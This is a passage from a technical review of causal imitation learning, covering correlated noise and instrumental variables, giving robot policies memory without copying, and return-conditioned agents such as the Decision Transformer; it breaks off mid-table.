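### Noise that the expert did not know about

Recordings can also mislead a learner because of disturbances that not even the expert observed. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a pilot flying a drone through persistent wind. The wind changes the recorded heading, which changes the drone's position a moment later, when the same wind is still blowing. Position and heading are then correlated for a reason unrelated to the pilot's decisions. The paper offers this correlation as another possible explanation for the copying seen in cloned policies.

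A small calculation shows the size of the effect. Let sₜ be the drone's distance to the right of its intended line and aₜ its recorded sideways movement, so that sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + aₜ. The pilot tries to correct half of the error at each step, but each gust u lasts for two steps:

aₜ = −0.5 sₜ + uₜ + uₜ₋₁

If the gusts are independent with variance 1, the average of sₜ² is 4. A linear regression of movement on position gives a slope of −0.25 instead of −0.5, because the gust uₜ₋₁ influenced both position and movement. More recordings would not change this slope. The clone therefore corrects only half as strongly as the pilot, and in the same wind its average squared distance from the line rises from 4 to 8.

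Economists deal with this problem using an instrumental variable. This is a variable that influences the input, is independent of the noise, and affects the output only through the input. The previous position sₜ₋₁ qualifies, because it helps determine the present position but came before both gusts that disturb the present movement. Swamy and colleagues look for a policy π whose predictions are right on average for every value of the instrument:

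E[aₜ | sₜ₋₁] = E[π(sₜ) | sₜ₋₁]

In the drone example, the slope is then the average of aₜsₜ₋₁ divided by the average of sₜsₜ₋₁. This gives −1.5 / 3 = −0.5, which is the pilot's true correction.

Two algorithms, DoubIL and ResiduIL, use this condition. DoubIL learns which states tend to follow each previous state, draws new samples of the present state, optionally from a simulator, and fits the policy to those samples. ResiduIL runs entirely offline and trains two networks against each other. One network is the policy, and the other looks for errors in the policy that the previous state predicts. Both algorithms did better than plain cloning on simulated control tasks. Both require the noise to add to the expert's intended action. If the noise lasts longer, the instrument must be an earlier state, which predicts the present state less well.

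*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) combines this kind of noise with a context that only the expert knows. In its example of airline ticket pricing, experts know about seasonal demand but not about the changing operating costs that also disturb prices. If noise at one time is independent of noise k steps later, the history up to k steps ago can serve as the instrument. The paper's algorithm, DML-IL, first learns to generate the last k steps from that older history, then trains a policy on the generated histories.

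Shao and colleagues trained each method on 40 recordings of 500 steps. In the pricing task, ordinary cloning earned little more than a random policy, with or without the history as an input. ResiduIL did better, and DML-IL came closest to the expert. DML-IL also did best on three simulated robots with a changing target speed. Its advantage shrank as the noise lasted longer, and in the pricing task with k = 20 it did about as well as ResiduIL, which does not account for the hidden context. The designer has to know k or an upper limit for it, and they acknowledge that one generally cannot verify k from data.

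DML-IL does not remove self-delusion, although it uses a history to infer a hidden context. Its target is the expert's average intended action given the whole history, including past actions. In the recordings, those past actions are the expert's and do reveal the context. Without noise, plain cloning on histories has the same target, so in the five-armed bandit DML-IL would learn the deluded 27%. Shao and colleagues did not compare DML-IL with a method that learns the interventional policy, so their reported rewards do not show how much this matters on their tasks.

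*Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) addresses recordings with noisy measurements. It uses those measurements as proxies, or imperfect indicators, of a variable that nobody recorded directly. This allows fully offline imitation without a valid instrument, so the method may suit data in which every earlier observation contains the noise.

### Varying the starting state

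For causal confusion, where the misleading input is visible, the designer may be able to identify it by choosing where the recordings begin. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, start the expert from randomly chosen states. An input that the expert uses must reflect something about the state, such as the angle of a pole the expert is balancing, so at the first step it will correlate with the chosen starting state. The expert's next few actions will also correlate with that state. A light that only displays the previous action is unrelated to the starting state.

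The algorithm keeps an input if some state variable is statistically related both to that input and to an action within a set number of steps, and masks it otherwise. Random starts matter because a natural start may share a cause with the misleading input. The two would then be correlated, and the algorithm would keep the input. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited recordings and under their assumptions, the algorithm never masks an input that influences the expert. It may still keep inputs that have no influence on the expert.

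They tested it on images of a cart balancing a pole and of a robot arm with two joints. A colored square or a moving dot in the corner of each image showed the expert's previous action. Over five training runs, the masked policies did much better than plain cloning. On the cart, they came close to policies trained with the corner covered by hand. On the arm, they still did worse than those policies, probably because the network that compressed the images had not fully separated the dot from the rest of the scene.

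The method requires neither a reward nor an expert to label the situations the learner encounters. But someone must record the expert from the chosen starting states, log the true state, and collect extra images from a random policy to train the compression. Old recordings will rarely meet these conditions. Like the masks de Haan and colleagues searched for, the method addresses causal confusion, not self-delusion.

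### Choosing a method

The table compares the methods by the assumptions and access they require. "Recordings only" means that the designer needs no access to the expert or the environment after the demonstrations are recorded.

| Method | Main assumptions | Access needed | Largest problem shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning from inputs chosen with a causal diagram | Correct diagram; suitable inputs exist | Recordings only | Simulated humanoid in a maze, over 1,000 steps, at 30.8% of the expert's success |
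| Inverse reinforcement learning with inputs chosen the same way | Correct diagram; influences of limited duration | Recordings and environment | Maze tasks of similar length, at 90% of the expert's success on average |
| Weighting recordings by their dynamics | Fixed context; every action recurs in every state | Recordings only | None; a proof for unlimited recordings of unlimited length |
| Inferring the context from exploration | Fixed context; recordings cover the situations the policy meets | Recordings and environment | Simulated four-legged robot with a hidden goal |
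| ResiduIL | Additive noise of limited duration; no context known only to the expert | Recordings only | Simulated robots |
| DML-IL | Additive noise with a known limit on its duration; history reveals the context | Recordings only | Three simulated robots with changing target speeds |
| Masking by varying the starting state | Separable inputs; expert uses only inputs that reflect the state | New expert recordings from chosen starts, and images from a random policy | Two-joint robot arm controlled from images |

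## Giving a robot or driving policy a memory without making it copy itself

In many robot tasks, the policy needs a fact that appears only in an earlier frame of the recording. This differs from a hidden context, which the recordings leave out. For example, a robot might have to put exactly two handfuls of marshmallows into a bowl that already holds a few, then press a button. No single image shows how many handfuls it has delivered, so a policy without memory has to guess when to stop.

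Cloned policies have often performed worse when given past images, even though those images should solve this problem. *BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested policies on four real-robot tasks that require memory, including this one. Policies that received only the current images scored 14.4% on average, compared with 12.8% for those that also received images from four or five earlier moments.

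### When history can help at all

Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DSSP*, give a formal condition. Let Aₜ be the expert's action at step t, Oₜ the current observation and Hₜ the recorded history. History can improve a clone's predictions if

I(Aₜ; Hₜ | Oₜ) > 0,

which means that the history carries information about the expert's action that the current observation lacks. Guan and colleagues prove that the lowest achievable training loss is then smaller with history than without it. If the expert relied on a fact that left no trace in the history, that fact adds nothing to this quantity, and a longer memory will not recover it.

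Copying can also satisfy the condition, because the condition is about predicting the expert. Drivers differ in how early they brake, so knowing that a driver was already braking improves the prediction even when the view of the road is enough to drive well. A designer should therefore also ask whether two moments that look alike call for different actions. They do in the marshmallow task, where the robot should fetch more after one handful and press the button after two.

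### Hiding or discounting past actions

ChauffeurNet, a 2018 driving system trained by behavior cloning, used dropout to discourage copying. During training, it randomly blanked the input describing the car's past motion so that the network could not always rely on it. Wen and colleagues tried dropout on the earlier frames given to six simulated robots. The resulting policies earned less reward than plain cloning with history on five of the six robots, and less than cloning from a single frame on five. They point out that the misleading input in ChauffeurNet was easy to isolate, whereas information about their robots' past actions was spread across many joint positions.

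Another early remedy leaves the input unchanged and gives extra weight in training to frames where the expert changed action. In the 100-frame traffic-light recording, copying made one error, while a policy that misjudged the light in 2% of frames made about two. If the frame where the light changes counts w times instead of once, copying has a weighted error of w, and reading the light has an average weighted error of 0.02 × (99 + w). Reading the light has the lower error once w exceeds about 2. At w = 10, the errors are 10 for copying and 2.2 for reading the light. The method takes little extra work because the weights come from the recorded actions, but it also gives extra weight to any frame where the demonstrator's hand slipped.

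Wen and colleagues instead removed the previous action from the network's internal features. Their method trains three networks together:

1. An encoder turns the recent frames into a list of features.
2. A decoder predicts the expert's next action from those features.
3. An adversary tries to recover the expert's previous action from the same features.

Training adjusts the encoder so that the decoder succeeds and the adversary fails. The next action usually resembles the previous one, so removing every trace of the previous action would also remove information the decoder needs. Wen and colleagues therefore also show the adversary the correct next action. The adversary can then infer whatever the two actions have in common without using the features, so training pushes the encoder to delete only what the previous action does not share with the next one. An information bottleneck, which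 penalizes the total amount of information in the features, discourages other irrelevant detail.

The average reward rose from 293 to 1,086 on Hopper, where the expert earned 1,780, and from 592 to 1,296 on the simulated walker, where the expert earned 2,428. On Humanoid it rose only from 565 to 671, far below the expert's 4,963. The Hopper results also show that prediction error is a poor guide to behavior. With the adversary but no bottleneck, the clone's squared error on held-out expert actions was about ten times that of plain cloning, yet it earned more than twice the reward.

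Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their method brought no significant improvement on camera images, which most robots now use. Later work on "past-action leakage" has the same aim and, according to Sobol Mark and colleagues, uses an information bottleneck to keep past actions out of the features. These methods require the designer to know in advance that the previous action is the misleading input. Like any method that hides past actions, they are not a suitable remedy for self-delusion.

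### Showing the policy where to look

If the misleading input appears at a particular place in the image, the designer can discourage the policy from relying on that place. A method called OREO does this without help from the demonstrator. It uses a network that divides images into regions and gives similar regions the same code. During training, OREO picks codes at random and hides every region that has them, which keeps the policy from depending too heavily on any one object.

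*GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) uses an eye tracker to record where the demonstrator looks. For each frame, it builds a map with a bright spot at the current gaze point and fainter, slightly wider spots at the gaze points from nearby frames. During training, a penalty pushes the network's last image-processing layer to be active where the person looked and inactive elsewhere. The finished policy does not need the eye tracker.

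The researchers recorded 1,160 minutes of people playing 15 Atari games and trained eight networks per method for each game. On ordinary screens, gaze and OREO each raised the average score by 13.0% over plain cloning. When the screen displayed a symbol for the previous action, the gain was 27.1% with gaze and 11.3% with OREO. But gaze did not undo most of the harm from the symbol. In 11 of the 15 games, the gaze-trained policy with the symbol on the screen scored lower than a plain clone playing on the ordinary screen.

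Banayeeanzade and colleagues also trained policies on 200 demonstrations of ten driving tasks in the CARLA simulator. Using gaze improved the driving score by 8.2% on routes from the training data and by 8.5% on unseen ones. These results come from one trained model per method. They state that the method is not designed to prevent copying. A gaze map could direct a network's attention away from a dashboard light, but the network can also infer past motion by comparing whole frames, and that information is not confined to one part of the image.

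*CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) lets the teacher attach physical markers to the relevant objects and describe the task in words. This reduced total teaching time in a user study. Like gaze, it helps with distracting objects rather than with memory.

### When a policy makes too little use of its past

Most of the early work on copying used regression policies, which output a single best action for each input. Many current robot policies are diffusion policies, which start from random numbers and remove noise in steps until a plausible sequence of actions remains. This lets them represent several ways of doing the same task.

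Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025, *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*) tested regression and diffusion policies for copying. They used Wen and colleagues' measure of how predictable a policy's next action is from its earlier ones. On three simulated tasks, the regression policies were more predictable than the demonstrators, as expected if they were copying. The diffusion policies were 10 to 100 times less predictable than the demonstrators. They had largely lost the connection between past and future actions, even though they received 16 frames of history.

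Their remedy, past-token prediction, trains the policy to output its past actions along with its future ones, so it must retain information about what the robot has been doing. The table gives average success over six simulated tasks, two of which were built to require memory.

| Type of policy | No history | Plain history | History with past-token prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 50% | 17% | 81% |
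| Regression | 31% | 65% | 68% |

Plain history made the diffusion policies much worse, but with past-token prediction they outperformed policies without history. On four real-robot tasks, past-token prediction averaged 70%, compared with 15% for policies without history. Plain history scored close to zero on three of the four.

The results for the regression policies are evidence against the usual account of copying. These policies' actions were more predictable than the demonstrators', yet adding plain history doubled their average success. On the two memory tasks, they succeeded 100% and 89% of the time. A policy can evidently rely on past actions to some extent and still perform well, at least when the task has a regular order.

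Past-token prediction strengthens the link between a policy's past and future actions, and self-delusion occurs when a policy relies too heavily on that link. The method therefore suits tasks where, as Torne and colleagues assume, the observations eventually reveal everything the demonstrator knew. If some of that context stays hidden, the method might make self-delusion worse.

### Predicting further ahead

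Sobol Mark and colleagues also trained diffusion policies by behavior cloning, but adding plain history did not make performance collapse in their simulated tasks. The team attributed the difference partly to action chunking, in which a policy predicts a sequence of future actions at once.

In one of their tasks, a robot enters the password 1112134 on nine buttons whose positions change in every episode. After a 1, the next digit may be 1, 2 or 3, so the policy must track how many buttons it has pressed. They trained one policy to predict 10 actions at a time and another to predict 50, then trained a classifier to read the number of presses from each policy's internal features.

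The classifier was accurate for both policies on the demonstrators' episodes. On the policies' own episodes, its error grew by a factor of 7.2 for the policy with 10-action chunks and 2.9 for the one with 50-action chunks. The policy with longer chunks was also better at entering the password. Chunk length made little difference to a policy that was told the number of presses, so the benefit of longer chunks was specific to policies that used history.

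Sobol Mark and colleagues tested whether long chunks help simply because the robot consults its own history less often. They trained a policy to predict 50 actions but let it carry out only 10 before predicting again. It still did much better than the policy trained to predict 10, so most of the benefit came from what the network had learned. A likely reason is that continuing the present motion is a good guess for the next few steps but a poor one for the next 50, when the arm may be moving toward a different button. To predict that far ahead, the network has to represent how far the task has progressed.

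This reasoning applies less well to driving. When a car is waiting at a red light, the image doesn't show when the light will change, however many actions the policy has to predict. Carrying out a long chunk of actions without new observations also delays the car's reactions, so a driving policy should predict far ahead but replan often.

### Does the policy need better features or more varied histories?

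Even with long chunks, policies with plain history still performed much worse than policies given the true state of the task. Sobol Mark and colleagues tried to close this gap by training the image encoder to predict the true number of buttons pressed, which should have been an ideal training signal.

This improved the encoder's accuracy on new recordings of the demonstrators, but on the robot's own runs, accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, close to the 14% expected from guessing among seven possible counts. The share of digits the robot entered correctly fell from 56% to 19%.

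They conclude that the bottleneck is coverage. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and skilled demonstrators produce only a small fraction of them. A robot that misses a button twice before hitting it has a history unlike any in the data. Extra training targets change what the network learns from the recorded histories but don't add examples of the missing ones.

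The password experiment alone does not prove this, because it shows only that a training target can reinforce unreliable cues when the designer applies it just to demonstrations. Better evidence for coverage comes from a task in which a robot replaces the mug in a coffee machine with another. With 200 demonstrations, a policy given plain history succeeded in 5% of runs. Adding demonstrations at first made it worse, perhaps because they contained more varied behavior, but with enough of them it matched the 60% that Sobol Mark and colleagues' best method had reached with the original 200.

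### Remembering a few key frames

That method, Big Picture Policies (BPP), replaces the full history with a handful of images of important events. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, picks them out:

1. The designer writes a yes-or-no question for the task, such as whether the robot has just picked up a mug.
2. The model answers it about once a second from the robot's wrist cameras.
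3. When the answer changes from no to yes, the system stores that moment as a key frame.
4. The policy receives the current images and the stored key frames.

Two runs that differ only in the number of failed grasps now give the policy much the same history, so 200 demonstrations cover far more of what the robot will encounter. The model takes 3 to 5 seconds to produce an output, so the system withholds key frames from the most recent 3 seconds during training.

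| Real-robot task | Current images only | Plain history | Past-token prediction | Key frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search six drawers for keys | 11.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 33.3% |
| Deliver two handfuls of marshmallows | 40.0% | 25.0% | 35.0% | 65.0% |
| Replace a mug | 0.0% | 5.0% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| Sort and restack a puzzle | 6.5% | 21.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% |
| All four tasks, on average | 14.4% | 12.8% | 31.8% | 53.6% |

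The puzzle figures are the average share of the task completed. Key frames and past-token prediction each finished the whole puzzle in only 2 of 18 runs. The drawer figures also come from 18 runs per method, so the advantage of key frames there is six successes against two or none for the other methods.

Past-token prediction helped with the mug and the puzzle, where the robot's past movements show how far it has got. It did not help with the drawers, where the robot pulls its arm back both when a drawer is empty and when it has failed to grasp the keys, so its past movements do not show whether it has finished with that drawer.

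Policies given plain history also failed in ways other than repeating the last action. In the marshmallow task, the robot sometimes replayed a typical demonstration regardless of what its cameras showed, carrying an empty gripper to the bowl and opening it, or going back for another grasp when it already held marshmallows.

Key frames can bring a similar error back. For the marshmallow task, the written instructions told the vision-language model to answer yes if the gripper was open above the bowl and had previously been closed. These conditions describe only the robot's movement, so the system was in effect taking the robot's own action as evidence of its result. Sobol Mark and colleagues report that the model occasionally counted a delivery when the gripper had been empty, and the robot then pressed the button too early. It would be safer to ask the model whether marshmallows had landed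 in the bowl.

### Learning the memory instead of selecting images

A newer method, *Workspace Models* (Dashora, Chen and colleagues, 2026), uses vision-language models during training rather than while the robot is operating. Two such models mark the important moments and objects in recorded demonstrations. An encoder then learns to compress the whole history into one short list of numbers, from which a second network has to reconstruct the marked parts of the images. The robot's policy receives a few recent versions of this summary instead of past images.

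Across three simulated tasks and one real-world task, the policy with the learned summary succeeded in 91.5% of runs on average, compared with 66.8% for a key-frame policy modeled on BPP. A planning step took 49 milliseconds with the learned summary, about 200 with key frames, and 41 for a policy without long memory. Dashora and colleagues built the key-frame policy themselves, so the comparison may understate how well BPP can perform.

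When a robot had to open the drawer where another robot had hidden a cube, the key-frame policy never chose the wrong drawer. All its failures were in control, such as freezing while opening a drawer. Policies with plain history often picked the right drawer but narrowly missed the handle. The extra images had given them the memory they needed but made their movements less precise. In a task that required counting five cubes, however, every method's failures were miscounts.

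The key-frame policy was also sensitive to timing. When Dashora and colleagues gave it perfectly timed key frames in both training and use, it still made mistakes. Randomly shifting the key frames' timing by a moderate amount during training improved the policy, but large shifts made it worse again. With perfect timing, the policy had learned from too narrow a range of histories, which is the coverage problem on a smaller scale.

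### The case for plain long histories

In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026), Agarwal, Wei and colleagues question whether such methods are necessary. They trained nearly 200 diffusion policies, varying the length of the history, the number of demonstrations and the network design.

Three of their simulated tasks need little memory. Policies lifted an object equally well with short and long histories, even with 25 demonstrations. In the other two tasks, fitting a square nut on a peg and pushing a T-shaped block, long histories lowered success when demonstrations were scarce. The loss shrank with more demonstrations, and for the nut it was no longer statistically significant at 200.

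In two further tasks, the robot must move an object to the center of a table and then return it to the side it came from. When the robot could grasp the object, long histories worked reasonably well with 12 demonstrations. When it could only push, they failed with 24 demonstrations but worked with 48. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that grasping needs less data because it tolerates error. The robot often gripped the brick more than a centimeter off center and still succeeded.

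They also tested memory separately from control by checking first whether the robot returned the object to either side, then whether it was the correct side. When policies with long histories managed the return, they usually chose the correct side, so the difficulty lay mainly in the movements, as in Dashora and colleagues' drawer task. Too little history can also make movement clumsy, so clumsiness is not a sign that a policy has too much. One grasping policy had only four frames of history, too few to distinguish the way out from the way back. It switched between the two, jerked the arm into unfamiliar positions, and dropped or missed the brick.

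A common network design joins the features from all frames into one long list and uses it to adjust the whole network. Agarwal and colleagues instead kept each frame's features separate and used cross-attention, which lets the network weigh the frames individually for each action. Their design did better with long histories and few demonstrations, but its advantage shrank with more data. The diffusion transformer that Torne and colleagues had used largely failed in the simulated comparisons, even after Agarwal and colleagues enlarged it. They suggest this may explain why plain history did so poorly in the earlier experiments.

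For small datasets, they propose training one policy on histories of many lengths. In the version that worked best with scarce data, training starts with short histories and gradually adds longer ones. The resulting policy's success rate was 1.25 to 2 times that of the best plain long-history policy, depending on the task, and matched that of the best short-history policy.

These results call for caution. Each comes from a single training run, and for most simulated tasks the researchers tested several saved versions of the policy and reported the best. Their "plain" policies also predicted past actions, not just future ones, as the original diffusion policy code does. When the researchers removed past-action prediction, they found that it had helped policies with long histories in two tasks at the middle data level but had made little difference with scarce data.

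### Where the two studies disagree

The results conflict most directly on the marshmallow task. Sobol Mark and colleagues got 25% success from plain history with 250 demonstrations. Agarwal and colleagues report high success over 20 trials with only 100 demonstrations. All three of their network designs performed similarly, so cross-attention cannot explain the difference.

But the two "plain histories" were quite different. Sobol Mark and colleagues gave the policy four past moments spaced three seconds apart, while Agarwal and colleagues gave it a history of 92 observations. A short event such as a drop can fall between samples that far apart, though Sobol Mark and colleagues say they chose the spacing to include enough information. The robots, cameras and final signal also differed. Agarwal and colleagues accept that the change of robot and setting could explain the result. Their result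 shows that a plain history can solve a task of this kind, but not that it would have done so on the other robot.

Results also differ on how freezing the image encoder affects performance. To save time and memory, Torne and colleagues trained the encoder with short histories, froze it, and then trained only the rest of the policy on long ones. They reported no loss of performance. Sobol Mark and colleagues found that freezing reduced success on the password task from 55.5% to 43.5%. Agarwal and colleagues found that freezing helped on the nut and T-block tasks, particularly when combined with past-action prediction, but not when the robot had to push a block and return it.

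The amount of data may explain part of this. Freezing the encoder leaves fewer ways to fit accidental details of a small dataset, but the password task had 600 demonstrations, several times as many as the tasks where freezing helped. The pushing task does not fit this explanation, since it had the fewest demonstrations of the three and freezing did not help. The encoder's earlier training may also matter. In the password experiment, the encoder had been trained only on single images, so nothing in that training favored extracting information useful for memory. Both options are easy enough to test.

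Despite their differences, both studies found that policies given plain history improve with more demonstrations, and both attribute the failures of plain history to the difference between the demonstrators' histories and the robot's own. Agarwal and colleagues found a telltale sign of causal confusion in the nut task: with few demonstrations and the common network design, longer histories lowered the error on held-out demonstrations but also lowered success. Ordinary data can close this gap between held-out error and success, which supports Spencer and colleagues' view that such failures are a form of covariate shift.

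The narrower explanation, that policies given a history repeat their last action, fits current robot policies less well. Torne and colleagues measured the opposite in diffusion policies. The robot that opened an empty gripper over the bowl was following the usual order of a demonstration rather than repeating a movement. Neither 2026 study measured repetition directly, and Agarwal and colleagues say that nobody has rigorously established how far causal confusion applies to diffusion policies.

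These results also don't show that more data cures self-delusion. The closest they come to a hidden context is the drawer search, where the demonstrator privately decided before each recording which cabinet to open first and in which direction to search. A clone can infer this plan from its own first choice, but the inference is harmless because the plan is unrelated to where the keys are. If the demonstrator had known where the keys were, the same inference would have given the clone a false belief that more recordings could not correct.

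### What to try, and in what order

No experiment has compared all these methods on the same tasks. The order below puts easier steps first and is based mostly on evidence from robot arms.

1. Train a policy without long memory and watch it fail. If it loses count, repeats finished steps or wavers between two plans, it probably needs history. If it only misses its grasps, more demonstrations are the better investment.
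2. Add plain history, have the policy predict long action chunks, and use a network that attends to each frame separately. Train it on half the demonstrations and then on all of them. If success is rising, collect more, and include failed attempts and recoveries.
3. If demonstrations are scarce, train on a mixture of history lengths, starting with short ones. This requires no extra labels and adds nothing to the finished policy.
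4. If a few recognizable events determine what to do next, give the policy key frames, or a learned summary if it must react quickly. Define each event by its result, not by the robot's movement.
5. Try past-token prediction where past movements reveal progress, with the image encoder both frozen and trainable. Leave out the additional step of sampling several action sequences and choosing the one that best matches the past. Torne and colleagues gained about 5% from it, but Agarwal and colleagues found no significant benefit.
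6. Use the older remedies for the specific problems they address. Extra weight on action changes suits driving data with long unchanging stretches, adversarial removal suits numerical inputs such as joint positions, and gaze or object masking suits visible distractions.

A policy can succeed more often without using its memory correctly. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) proposes pairing the same current situation with two different but plausible histories and checking whether the robot's decision fits the history it was given. In the marshmallow task, a tester could replace a history of one delivery with a history of two, and the robot should then press the button instead of fetching more. If the robot passes this test but still acts on things it never observed, the designer should look for a hidden context and turn to an expert, a simulator or recordings that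 identify it.

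## Agents that act by conditioning on a desired outcome

Behavior cloning needs a competent demonstrator, but many collections of recordings mix good attempts with bad ones. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, proposed a way to learn a good policy from such a mixture by supervised learning alone. They label each step of a recording with its return-to-go, the total reward the agent collected from that point on. A sequence model learns to predict each action from these labels and the past states and actions. To make the model act, the user enters a high return where the current episode's label would go, and the agent takes the predicted action. On Atari games and simulated control tasks, this did at least as well as the leading methods of its kind.

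Language-model developers do something similar when they sample many answers, keep the correct ones and fine-tune the model on them. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, treats both practices as one method, success conditioning. Let p(a | s) be the probability that the recorded agents took action a in state s. By Bayes' rule, the new policy is

π(a | s) = p(a | s, success) = p(a | s) × p(success | s, a) / p(success | s).

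The policy favors actions that often preceded success. But success also depended on chance and on what the recorded agents did next, and either can mislead the new agent.

### A gamble that sometimes paid off

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates the problem of chance with a choice between three actions. A safe action always pays 1. A gamble pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5 because its losses are large. A second gamble is also a bad bet and never pays exactly 1. The recorded agent chose each action a third of the time.

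Suppose the user asks for a return of 1. Of the recordings with that return, two thirds contain the safe action and one third contain the first gamble, so the policy takes that gamble a third of the time. Its average return is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17, although always taking the safe action would have returned 1. More recordings would not change these proportions.

The request also distorts the model's predictions about the world. In every recording labeled with a return of 1, the gamble paid off, so a model given that label will predict a win with certainty once it has gambled, although the true chance is one half. This resembles self-delusion, except that the misleading input is the requested return rather than the agent's own action. The label in the recordings reflected how chance had turned out because it was computed after the fact, but a label that the user types in carries no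 such information.

Paster and colleagues prove that a policy trained this way can reliably achieve a goal z only if conditioning on z leaves the environment's behavior unchanged:

p(next state | history) = p(next state | history, z).

The gamble violates this condition, because conditioning on a return of 1 raises the probability of a win from ½ to 1. The condition always holds in a deterministic environment, since repeating the same actions gives the same result. Most standard benchmarks were deterministic or nearly so, which hid the flaw. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved in 2022 that return conditioning finds the best policy only under strong assumptions, including nearly deterministic dynamics and recordings that cover expert behavior.

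Russo gives a more favorable result for outcomes that are simply success or failure. If the model fits the data exactly, conditioning on success never lowers the success rate. In the gamble, if "success" means a return of exactly 1, conditioning raises the success rate from the recorded agent's 1/2 to 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6. But this definition of success ignores how bad a failure is. Russo warns of the same mismatch whenever designers convert a return into success or failure by setting a threshold.

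The guarantee also assumes that the recorded agents acted only on information the learner can see, so it does not cover recordings of experts who knew a hidden context.

The improvement can be tiny. Russo's example has two slot-machine arms that succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, and a recorded agent that pulls each half the time. Conditioning on success gives a policy that pulls the better arm 50.5% of the time, which raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005. That is 1% of the possible gain, even though the data would easily show which arm is better. In general, the relative gain at a state is at least the variance of the actions' success rates divided by the square of their average. The policy improves a lot only where the recorded agents' choices made a large difference.

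### Replacing the outcome with an average

Paster and colleagues' own remedy, ESPER, replaces each recording's return with an average over similar behavior:

1. One network sorts the recordings into groups. Training rewards it when the groups help to predict the agent's actions and penalizes it when they help a second network to predict what the environment does next.
2. A further network learns the average return of each group.
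3. The policy learns to predict actions from the state and this average.

In the gambling task, if recordings of the same action are grouped together, every recording of the first gamble gets the label −2.5, whether or not the gamble paid. A request for an outcome of 1 then selects only the safe action.

With the requested return tuned for the best result, ESPER scored the maximum of 1.0 on this task and the Decision Transformer scored −0.02. On a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, ESPER scored 0.81 and the Decision Transformer 0.57. Increasing the data twentyfold, to 5 million frames, did not help the Decision Transformer. ESPER also outscored the Decision Transformer at Connect Four against a partly random opponent, but the margin is unclear because the paper's table gives the Decision Transformer a best score of 0.8, while the text gives at most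 0.2. All these figures come from three training runs. Paster and colleagues caution that ESPER needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment and that its adversarial training can be sensitive to settings.

Other researchers label actions with estimated values instead. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes variants of the Decision Transformer that compute their targets by dynamic programming, which calculates an action's value from the values of the states it can lead to. Another option is to label an action with its advantage, which is how much better it is than the average action in the same state. These estimates average over many episodes, so luck affects them much less than it affects the outcome of a single episode.

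The robotics company Physical Intelligence ran the largest real-world test of advantage conditioning. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict how many steps remain until a task succeeds. They used its predictions to label each recorded action as having a positive or negative advantage, trained the robot's policy with this label as an input, and set the label to positive when the robot acted. The robot then practiced, sometimes with human corrections, and they retrained both networks on the results. On folding varied laundry and making espresso, the method more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. These gains can't be attributed to removing luck alone, since the robot also learned from its own mistakes and from people.

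How much luck remains depends on how the designer calculates the advantage. Amin and colleagues define it as the rewards over the next several steps, plus the predicted value of the state reached, minus the predicted value of the starting state, so chance events during those steps still affect it. *D&A* (2026), a November paper on robot learning, subtracts a single average for the whole dataset from each recorded return. This shifts every return by the same amount, so conditioning on the result is equivalent to conditioning on the raw return, which includes luck.

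The label may also have little effect on what the policy does. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) reports that earlier advantage-conditioned policies responded poorly to the label, and that conditioning on a fixed high advantage can take the policy outside its training data. The paper proposes changes to training that make policies more responsive.

It is also doubtful whether the Decision Transformer is worth its complexity. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, discarded the poor recordings and trained a small ordinary network to imitate the rest. On tasks that gave a reward only at the end, this method beat the Decision Transformer on seven of nine simulated locomotion datasets, averaged 78.2 against 75.4, and trained in about a third of the time. It does not solve the problem of luck, however,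 because the filter keeps a recording in which a bad gamble paid off as readily as one in which the agent chose well.

### Good openings that weak players waste

Conditioning on a return makes a model overestimate the chance of lucky outcomes, and it can also make the model underestimate how good its own later choices will be. Raymond Douglas and colleagues named this second error predictor-policy incoherence in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*. The agent chooses its actions as if the average agent in the training data would choose the later ones.

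In their example game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times in a row. The best strategy is to choose three diamonds, which always wins. A player who opens with a heart wins half the time, whatever they choose later. A player who opens with a diamond and later chooses a heart always loses.

Suppose the training data come from players who choose every card at random. After opening with a diamond, such a player wins only if the next two cards are also diamonds, which happens one time in four. After opening with a heart, the player wins one time in two. Among winners, the share who opened with a diamond is

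(½ × ¼) / (½ × ¼ + ½ × ½) = 1/3.

A model conditioned on winning therefore opens with a heart two times in three. Yet it would win every time if it opened with a diamond, because it would then choose diamonds for the rest of the game, as every winner who opened that way did.

The model's prediction about the random players is correct. In *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, Karwowski and Douglas (2025) explain that conditioning finds the actions that lead to success if the recorded players make the later choices, whereas the agent needs the actions that lead to success if it makes those choices itself. Predicting the recorded players more accurately does not correct the error, and neither does removing chance from the environment.

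The remedy is to let the conditioned model play, retrain it on the games it plays, and condition on winning again. Let d be the model's current probability of opening with a diamond. It now wins every game that opens with a diamond and half of the others, so after retraining and conditioning the probability becomes

d′ = d / (d + (1 − d) × ½).

The odds of a diamond double each time:

| Policy | Probability of opening with a diamond | Probability of winning |
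|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
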